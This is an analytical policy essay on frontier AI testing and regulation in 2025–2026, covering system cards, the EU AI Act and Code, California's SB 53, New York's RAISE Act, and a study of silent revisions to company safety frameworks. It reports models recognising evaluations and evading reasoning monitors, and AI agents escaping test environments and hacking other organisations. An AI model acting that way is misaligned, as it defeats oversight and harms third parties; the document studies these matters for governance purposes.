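Developers look for test awareness in the reasoning that models write before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model writes in its reasoning about how its answer will be graded or rewarded. The measure misses reasoning that the model does not write out, so a falling score could mean either that the model is less aware of tests or that it writes about them less. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

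Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Its November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

OpenAI does not conclude that its tests are worthless, but it regards training as the main way to prevent bad behaviour. With GPT-6 Astra, it extended its monitoring for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) to all outside use in which the model operates tools. The wider monitoring is sensible when tests may mislead, but some of the evidence then comes only after release, when the people pre-deployment testing should protect are already using the model.

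In its August report, Anthropic addresses the same problem through a chain of claims: the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, the expected harm from their known faults is low, undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably contain most of the remaining risk. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

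Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, but their main reason differed from the report's. They relied mostly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

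Anthropic and its critics can both fairly cite the review, Anthropic as agreement and the critics as a warning. I would give the criticism more weight, because Anthropic could have blocked it and because an argument based on the models' limited capabilities holds only until they improve. METR's second review suggests that this may happen soon. METR again found catastrophic risk to be low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. That threshold does not measure misalignment, but a model that can do more research on its own also has fewer of the limits that the October judgement relied on.

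### Arguing from a shared text

If an interpretive community in Johnstone's sense exists, companies should defend themselves by interpreting the common text, informed peers should object to bad interpretations, and the interpretations should move closer together over time. The first condition largely holds. Google insisted that it was keeping the Seoul commitments, and OpenAI relied on a term central to both pledges. Neither denied that developers have a duty to test their best models and report on them. Even xAI, which was silent at first, later defended itself. After publishing its framework in August 2025, it released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, that gave dishonest answers 71.9% of the time on a test of lying under pressure, above the framework's limit of 50%. xAI wrote that few people would use the model as a general assistant, so the result was not a serious concern at present.

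Researchers at other labs also objected, but as individuals. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch of Grok 4 without a report "reckless" and a departure from the practice of other major labs. Futurism reported that Boaz Barak of OpenAI named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and China's DeepSeek as companies that customarily publish such reports. Both men work for xAI's rivals and so have a motive to criticize it, but Barak also credited four of OpenAI's other competitors, which makes a purely commercial motive less likely. The government institutes have been less outspoken. Google, not AISI, disclosed that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro late. AISI depends on companies' goodwill, which gives it good reason to leave such announcements to them.

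The evidence of convergence is mixed. Google had said it would publish a model card with the production version, but it published one at the preview stage, well before the final release. This was more than its own interpretation required, and criticism was most likely the reason. xAI went from publishing no card to publishing one on launch day. OpenAI, Anthropic and METR all now accept that a clean test result cannot prove a model safe. But OpenAI could still make the argument it made about GPT-4.1 in 2025.

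The Seoul commitments constrained companies to some extent, since Google and xAI backed down when their excuses became too embarrassing to maintain. Sceptics can still point out that the text uses the phrase "as appropriate" four times, and that every company in these disputes claimed compliance or could have done. Google and xAI also conceded little, as each agreed only to publish a document about tests it said it had already run. Google's late delivery to AISI drew much less attention, although it matters more for safety and would have been harder to put right. This pattern is more consistent with companies signaling support for testing norms than with their having internalized them.

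The parliamentarians who wrote to Google could not compel it to act. Congress had more leverage over the Reagan administration, whose reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty failed partly because Congress could withhold money. PauseAI UK had picked Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The group's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that voluntary commitments were "just not working".

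Better-drafted rules would settle some of these disputes. Ziosi and colleagues separate problems that persist because the science is unsettled from those that persist because people agree on what to do but don't do it. Late safety reports are mostly a failure to follow through, and a rule that set a deadline would settle the dispute over them. How to test models that recognise tests is an unsettled scientific problem, so a stricter rule could only require companies to run tests that nobody yet knows how to trust. In April 2025, Bankston had already called for lawmakers to write and enforce clear transparency requirements if companies kept falling short of their promises.

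## Testing duties enter European and American state law, 2025–2026

When Bankston called for binding rules in April 2025, the European Union had already passed its AI Act but was still working out what it meant in practice. The Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and imposes extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's revoked executive order.

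Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, roughly what developers call red-teaming. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Unlike Biden's order, which only made companies report whatever tests they had run, Article 55 requires them to test. It doesn't specify when the tests must take place. Under a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, providers should evaluate a model before they first put it on the market, but recitals only help courts interpret a law and don't create duties.

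### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act also leaves open what counts as a good enough evaluation. The European Commission had independent experts answer this in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which it published on 10 July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The chapter's drafters came from the small group of specialists who had shaped earlier testing policy, including Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped set up AISI.

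Signatories must write a safety framework before releasing a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has published the Code's measures alongside the text of company frameworks. The Code's measure on thresholds requires companies to define measurable limits of acceptable risk and justify them, according to the institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). The next measure requires them to base "go/no-go decisions" on whether the risk is acceptable, according to its *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Companies had promised much the same at Seoul.

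The Code goes well beyond Seoul on outside testing. Signatories must have independent external evaluators test their models, but *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes two exemptions. A company may skip outside evaluation if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Companies judge similarity partly by benchmark scores, so the first exemption should help those behind the leaders more than a company with the most capable model yet, which has no comparable model to cite. The second depends on how many qualified evaluators exist. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, held a workshop on who should qualify (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*).

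The Decoder reported that the first draft of the Code named the AI Office as a possible pre-release tester. The final version leaves companies to appoint their own evaluators.

Signatories must send the AI Office a report on each model before it goes on the market, but they only have to publish a summary, and only if it would help others assess or reduce the risks. They must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. They must also review their frameworks at least once a year, explain in a changelog how and why each update changed the framework, and send the update to the AI Office within five business days, as Zhu notes.

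### Who signed

Companies that sign the voluntary Code can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while those that refuse must prove compliance in some other way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Most of the others are small European firms that are unlikely to have a model with systemic risk. xAI signed only the safety chapter. None of the signatories is Chinese.

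Meta refused to sign the Code, citing legal uncertainties (PPC Land, 2025), and complained that it went beyond the Act. The second objection is strongest on outside evaluators, since Article 55 does not mention them and the recital recommends them only "as appropriate".

Nine of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments also signed at least the safety chapter. One of them, Mistral, never published the framework it had promised at Seoul. If Mistral now sells a model with systemic risk, it must give the AI Office a framework and can be fined for not having one.

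### California's law on published promises

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

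The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not order developers to test their models. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protections, outside assessors, the security of model weights, and risks from using models inside the company. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outsiders were involved.

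California therefore requires testing only to the extent that a company's own framework promises it. If one company promises trials with volunteers before every release, another promises only a set of multiple-choice questions, and both run only the questions, only the first has broken the law. A company that wants to limit its legal risk has a reason to promise less. The framework must also describe the company's approach to outside assessment, but a statement that the company uses it "where appropriate" would meet this requirement.

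The law does settle some of the disputes of 2025, assuming the models crossed California's threshold. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, unless the purpose is mainly to develop or evaluate it, so Google could not call a free public release "experimental" and publish the report three weeks later. xAI's 42-day delay with Grok 4 would also be a violation. OpenAI's argument that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model would depend on how much computing went into it, which OpenAI knows and outsiders can only estimate.

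Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use of their models, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

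### New York and the federal challenge

New York ended up with a similar law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. Lawmakers replaced much of the text with California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) describes. They also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a company $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

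Some differences remain, including New York's 72-hour deadline for developers to report an incident. A new office within the state's financial regulator can also write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). That power could matter more than the reporting deadline, because the office might require details that the statute leaves out.

| | EU: AI Act and Code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
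|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Testing | Compulsory for models with systemic risk | Only what the company's framework promises | Only what the company's framework promises |
| Outside testers | The Code requires them, with two exemptions | The company describes its approach and how far it used them | State regulator can add rules |
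| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The federal government has tried to stop states from making such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, which stays in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

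New York amended its law after Trump's order instead of abandoning it, and law firms were still telling clients in the summer of 2026 to prepare for January. The Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Their victory probably makes Congress less likely to pass a law that cancels the states' rules without replacing them.

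### From company policy to law and back

California's legislators acknowledged that SB 53 drew on existing industry practice. One of the law's opening findings is that the major developers "have already voluntarily established" the use and publication of safety frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all of them report consistently enough. The statute also lets companies put the required information in "a system card or model card", the industry's names for its safety reports.

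SB 53's clause on anonymous reporting closely resembles one in an earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic promised "a process through which Anthropic staff may anonymously notify" an executive of possible breaches of the policy. SB 53 requires "a reasonable internal process through which a covered employee may anonymously disclose information" about breaches of the law or grave dangers. The law also requires monthly updates for the person who made the report and quarterly briefings for directors, and it bars sharing the report with any officer or director accused in it. But it covers only employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of safety incidents, whereas Anthropic's process was open to all staff.

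Despite the resemblance, the legislators may not have copied Anthropic. American listed companies have had to offer anonymous channels for complaints about accounting since 2002, and any lawyer might have used similar words. It is more certain that the legislators borrowed the rule on which models count. SB 53 covers those whose training took "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", the same phrase as in Biden's order. Trump revoked that federal definition in January 2025, and it became state law a year later.

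Companies have also adopted wording from the laws. On 19 December 2025 Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it believes best practice should be, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law.

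Anthropic's voluntary policy and its compliance framework cover different risks. By Anthropic's account, in July 2026 the voluntary policy had thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The compliance framework covered cyberattacks, a wider range of weapons, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation. SB 53 does not mention manipulation, but the EU Code requires signatories to assess it as one of four risks. Anthropic added tiers for manipulation in March 2026, and the changelog for that update also uses the European term "four systemic risk categories". Zhu observes that the framework's promise to publish and justify material changes within 30 days follows SB 53 "almost verbatim".

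A large developer breaks Californian law if it fails to comply with its own framework. By keeping its voluntary policy separate from that framework, Anthropic can make ambitious promises in the policy with less risk of a penalty. This could encourage the company to promise more in the policy, or to move its hardest commitments out of the framework and into a document that no regulator enforces. A court might still treat both documents as the company's framework.

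Other companies adopted the law's minimum as their own rule. In February 2026 Microsoft changed how often it planned to discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve, the interval in both the Code and SB 53, saying it was aligning the schedule "with regulatory obligations". In June 2026 xAI replaced its 50% limit on dishonest answers with "systemic risk acceptance criteria", including a margin of security. The new wording is closer to the Code's but contains nothing that outsiders can check.

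### The first questions from Brussels

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Since then the AI Office has been able to demand information, get access to a model and evaluate it, order a company to withdraw it, and impose fines. An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August covers the technical means of access and the choice of independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that the AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on safety.

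On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests, each headed "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The questions came weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. Both companies volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

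According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said more generally that the AI Office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

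On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development on a model before the provider puts it on the market, and both escapes happened during tests. "Testing in real world conditions" falls outside the exemption, but the Act defines this as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an agent that escaped by accident.

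If the models were not yet on sale, the text of the Act supports the lawyers' argument. But under a broad reading of the exemption, the Act would oddly require a company to test a dangerous model without regulating the dangers of the test itself. Officials could argue more narrowly that the incidents were a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to Bloomberg's sources. The Commission would then be judging the company's assessment rather than the experiment. That case seems more promising, especially against a company that later sold the model. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had also notified the EU of its agent's hack under the Act, which at least suggests that its own lawyers did not want to rely on the exemption.

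California would probably have had a weaker legal basis to act. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into several companies without hurting anyone might not meet either definition.

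In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers say the European rules have a more basic weakness, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself.

### What compulsion does to the evidence

European regulators can now punish a company that does not test a model with systemic risk, so testing is no longer much evidence of what a company believes. The same applies to hiring an outside evaluator, at least for companies that signed the Code. Evidence of a company's beliefs has to come from voluntary steps, such as giving unreleased models to the British and American institutes or publishing a tester's unwelcome findings. Meta is bound by Article 55 but not by the Code, so if it has outsiders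 test its most capable models as thoroughly as the signatories do, the Code's rule on evaluators cannot be the reason.

It is easier to show that the industry influenced the laws than that it believed in testing. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, saying the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many rivals already followed. It also praised the bill for avoiding the technical mandates of SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024, and added that without such a law, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety programmes to compete. A company that believed in testing would support such a law, but so would one that wanted to burden less careful rivals without having to change much itself.

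The changes that legislators made to the bills suggest that they took more than ideas from the industry. An earlier version of SB 53 required annual audits by independent third parties, according to LegiPlex. Few companies had promised such audits in their frameworks, and the final law does not require them. New York lowered its penalties and adopted California's text. In both states, the duties that remained were mostly those that the leading developers had already accepted. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law and recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's.

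## How companies revised their safety frameworks, 2024–2026

By the summer of 2026, seven of the twelve companies with safety frameworks had revised them. When a large developer does this, it also changes part of its legal duties in California. xAI and Google DeepMind issued new versions while Stelling and colleagues were still scoring the old ones, and some commitments had become weaker or vaguer without a clear explanation. In February 2025, for instance, xAI wrote what it "would" do, but in August it gave itself discretion in several of the same places. Stelling and colleagues warned that a company's practice may stay the same even when the wording of its framework changes. They also noted that outsiders can hardly tell whether a company is adapting its commitments or retreating from them unless it lists its changes and gives reasons.

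### Tracing 710 commitments

To measure that problem, Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of the twelve frameworks and whatever each company published to explain its revisions. Some companies wrote changelogs and others only an announcement. Anthropic often published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, while xAI published no explanation. Zhu traced 12 of the 19 revisions in detail, leaving out mainly those with redlines.

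Zhu counted any statement that binds a company to a practice as a commitment, whether the wording was as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". For each one, Zhu looked for a counterpart in the next version of the framework and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Together with the new commitments, this gave 710 entries.

A change is material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how firmly it binds the company, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Replacing "will" with "aim to" is material, but rewording a promise without changing its force is not. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

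For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn which commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta stated in its changelog that its response to a "high" risk had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so Zhu coded that change as announced. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had given progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example. In September 2025 the company removed the figure and the years, and announced only that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu coded this as partly announced because DeepMind named the kind of commitment but did not explain how this one had changed.

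In its 2023 trial framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The April 2025 version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog covered the change.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a company's account does not identify. If a revision contains *M* material changes, of which *P* are partly announced and *S* are silent, there are two versions of the rate:

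- strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*
- lenient rate = *S* / *M*

OpenAI's revision contained 42 material changes. Its changelog announced 18 of them, partly announced 14 in vague terms, and omitted 10. The unannounced share is 24% if partly announced changes count as announced, and 57% if they don't.

### What the companies changed

| Revision | Form of the company's account | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
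|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | Itemised | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI trial version to 2 (April 2025) | Itemised | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | Narrative | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version (February 2026) | Itemised | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | Narrative | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
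| Meta 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | Itemised | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | Itemised | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 (July 2026) | Narrative | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions (February 2025 to June 2026) | None | 43 | 23 | 22 | – | – |

The eight revisions with an account contained 392 material changes. Of these, 252 (64%, 95% confidence interval 59 to 69%) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30%) on the lenient one. Zhu leaves out xAI because the rate is undefined without an account to check. Counting all 88 of xAI's changes as silent would raise the two rates to 71% and 43%.

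Longer explanations did not help readers much. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 had more than 14,000 words and left 67% of the changes unidentified on the strict reading, while Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 had 358 words and left 48% unidentified. Companies that listed more separate items tended to leave less out, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. Legal duties to explain revisions do not seem to have helped either. On the strict reading, the share of changes left unidentified was 60% for the three revisions before California's law took effect and 67% for the five since. Zhu therefore proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction.

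Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it elsewhere. (The rows of Zhu's table add up to 307, which leaves the percentage the same.) This figure excludes the 173 commitments that companies added. Counting every addition as a strengthening would give 250 changes for the better and 230 for the worse. That would be too generous, since a new promise to "consider" something also counts as an addition, but it shows that companies made new promises while loosening many old ones.

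Two revisions from April 2026 went against the trend. Google DeepMind strengthened ten commitments in version 3.1 and weakened six. Meta strengthened 13 commitments, weakened 11 and added 57 to a framework that had contained 49. In March 2025, however, Meta had narrowed its framework without changing the version number. The original covered models that match or exceed the frontier, as the Seoul commitments do, but the replacement covered only those that exceed it.

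Companies were more open about strengthening a commitment than about weakening one. On the strict reading, 130 of 187 weakenings were silent (70%), against 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%). The same was true within seven of the eight revisions, but four of those seven contained only two to four strengthenings each. Google DeepMind identified eight of the ten strengthenings in its version 3.1 and none of the six weakenings. Without that revision, the gap would be narrower, with 69% of weakenings and 59% of strengthenings silent.

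The gap nearly disappears if vague descriptions count as disclosure, since companies left out 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings altogether. Most of the gap comes from the vague descriptions, which companies gave for 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings.

### How reliable the coding is

Zhu was the only human coder. A Claude model coded the entries first, and Zhu checked 244 of the 710 individually. Claude models later recoded every entry three times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 where any of them disagreed with the existing codes. Anthropic makes Claude, and Anthropic's policy accounts for 165 of the 392 changes, so a human coder with no stake in the result would have been especially useful.

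The coders agreed closely on whether a change was material and in which direction it went, but much less on whether the company had announced it. Two further Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries, and their agreement with Zhu's codes on this last question was 0.59 and 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was over whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

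Zhu's re-examination lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, but it cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. The strict rate is therefore safer to quote, though under it a vague announcement counts as no announcement. The strict rate also depends on the unit counted, and fell to 49% when Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments.

Zhu did not compare AI companies with another industry, so the study can't show whether 64% is high for documents of this kind. Banks and hospitals may explain their policy changes no better. Zhu also doesn't infer motives, since a silent change may be an oversight.

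### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2026 revision weakened more commitments than any other in the study. Anthropic had described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

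Anthropic kept its Level 3 protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Stronger security, roughly enough to stop most state-backed thieves from stealing a model's weights, became an industry recommendation. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay a model for safety reasons in only two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risks, and Anthropic must then at least match them. Neither promise applies if some leading companies are careful and one is not, which seems the most likely situation.

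Anthropic must also now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks. It must keep a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grade its own progress. A Risk Report needs outside review only if it covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that readers could not judge its conclusions.

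In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial with volunteers, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly and now put competitiveness first. Third, one company could not meet the most demanding requirements alone. The think tank RAND had judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic added that it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

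Anthropic also based the policy on the argument that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund accept that the competition problem is real, but they worry mainly that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, whereas a Risk Report that admits high risk and justifies the release anyway would attract much less attention. They also fear that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding reports or roadmaps.

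Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than it looked. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards a global catastrophe. In 2024 a footnote extended the exception to cases where any rival was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Many readers still took the pause as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Williams and Freund conclude that it is better to drop a promise openly than to keep one the company would not honour. They initially reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive after studying the reports and the roadmap.

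The timing is harder to defend. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In Anthropic's favour, it had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for its stronger future models, and it published one for Opus 4.6 that same day.

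Anthropic soon told American securities regulators, on 10 November, that it had met the higher threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model probably fell short. Version 3.0 tied this threshold to roadmap goals and outside review, so reaching it does not by itself require a pause.

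Anthropic announced the end of its unilateral promises at length, but other changes were easier to miss. Of the 86 material changes in version 3.0, Zhu found that Anthropic had announced 28, partly announced 31 and left 27 unannounced. One unannounced change removed a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Another moved the company's security audits into its compliance framework, where the wording is looser. Anthropic also dropped its rule that a fourfold increase in effective compute triggers full testing. It announced the new schedule for Risk Reports but did not mention that the reports replaced this trigger.

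Version 3.0 drew criticism again in October, when Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included it in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. He also objected that Anthropic's compliance framework, the document with legal force, had no binding provisions on models used inside the company. According to Mowshowitz, Dario Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility and listed costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, including its support for SB 53 and its strict biological filters.

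Anthropic has since changed the policy four more times, with a redline each time. Version 3.2 gave the company's oversight trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also met some of its roadmap goals, including finishing an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October, nearly three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Williams and Freund had argued that a company that blames competition for its weaker promises should push harder for regulation. On 19 October Anthropic said it would produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

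### Decoupling, secrecy, learning or drift

Zhu considers two explanations for the silent changes, structural secrecy and decoupling. Structural secrecy is a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. In a large organisation, specialists see only their own part of the work, and no one sees how the small departures add up. The people who write a framework's changelog would then record the changes they meant to make and overlook the rest. This fits the third of changes that companies announced only in general terms, but Zhu argues that it doesn't explain why companies would be vaguer about weakening their frameworks than about strengthening them. Decoupling does, because an organisation that keeps up a formal structure for outsiders has reason to advertise what it adds and say little about what it loosens. Zhu allows for a more innocent version, in which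 changelog writers are simply proud of the new parts.

Decoupling is a plausible but uncertain interpretation. The difference between weakenings and strengthenings comes almost entirely from the vague announcements, the category on which the coders agreed least. Meyer and Rowan wrote about organisations whose practice departs from their policy, whereas Zhu compared policies with announcements, which are weak evidence of practice. OpenAI quietly dropped its promise of government access in April 2025, but the following month it began giving Britain's institute some of the deepest access any developer has described. Anthropic's version 3.0 fits Meyer and Rowan's account even less well, because the company lowered its policy to what it thought it could do instead of keeping a more impressive promise.

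Companies may also have revised their frameworks because of what they learned from using them. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses. It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline, some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, and in one area the tests did not establish the sixfold safety margin the policy required. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its own compliance. It extended the testing interval to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed work.

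The same episode could also be an early sign of drift. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies another of Vaughan's ideas to AI companies. On shuttle flights before the *Challenger* launch, engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the boosters. Because each shuttle came back safely, managers gradually came to see the erosion as acceptable. The night before the launch, the engineers who wanted to delay had to prove that launching was unsafe. The rules had shifted with experience, so nobody had to break them or act in bad faith.

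Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of such drift: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, structural secrecy and weakening independent oversight. They find all four in AI development, where companies race one another, treat each uneventful release as evidence of safety, separate safety staff from those who decide on launches, and write and enforce their own testing rules. They compare this self-regulation with the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which Boeing employees did much of the regulator's safety analysis.

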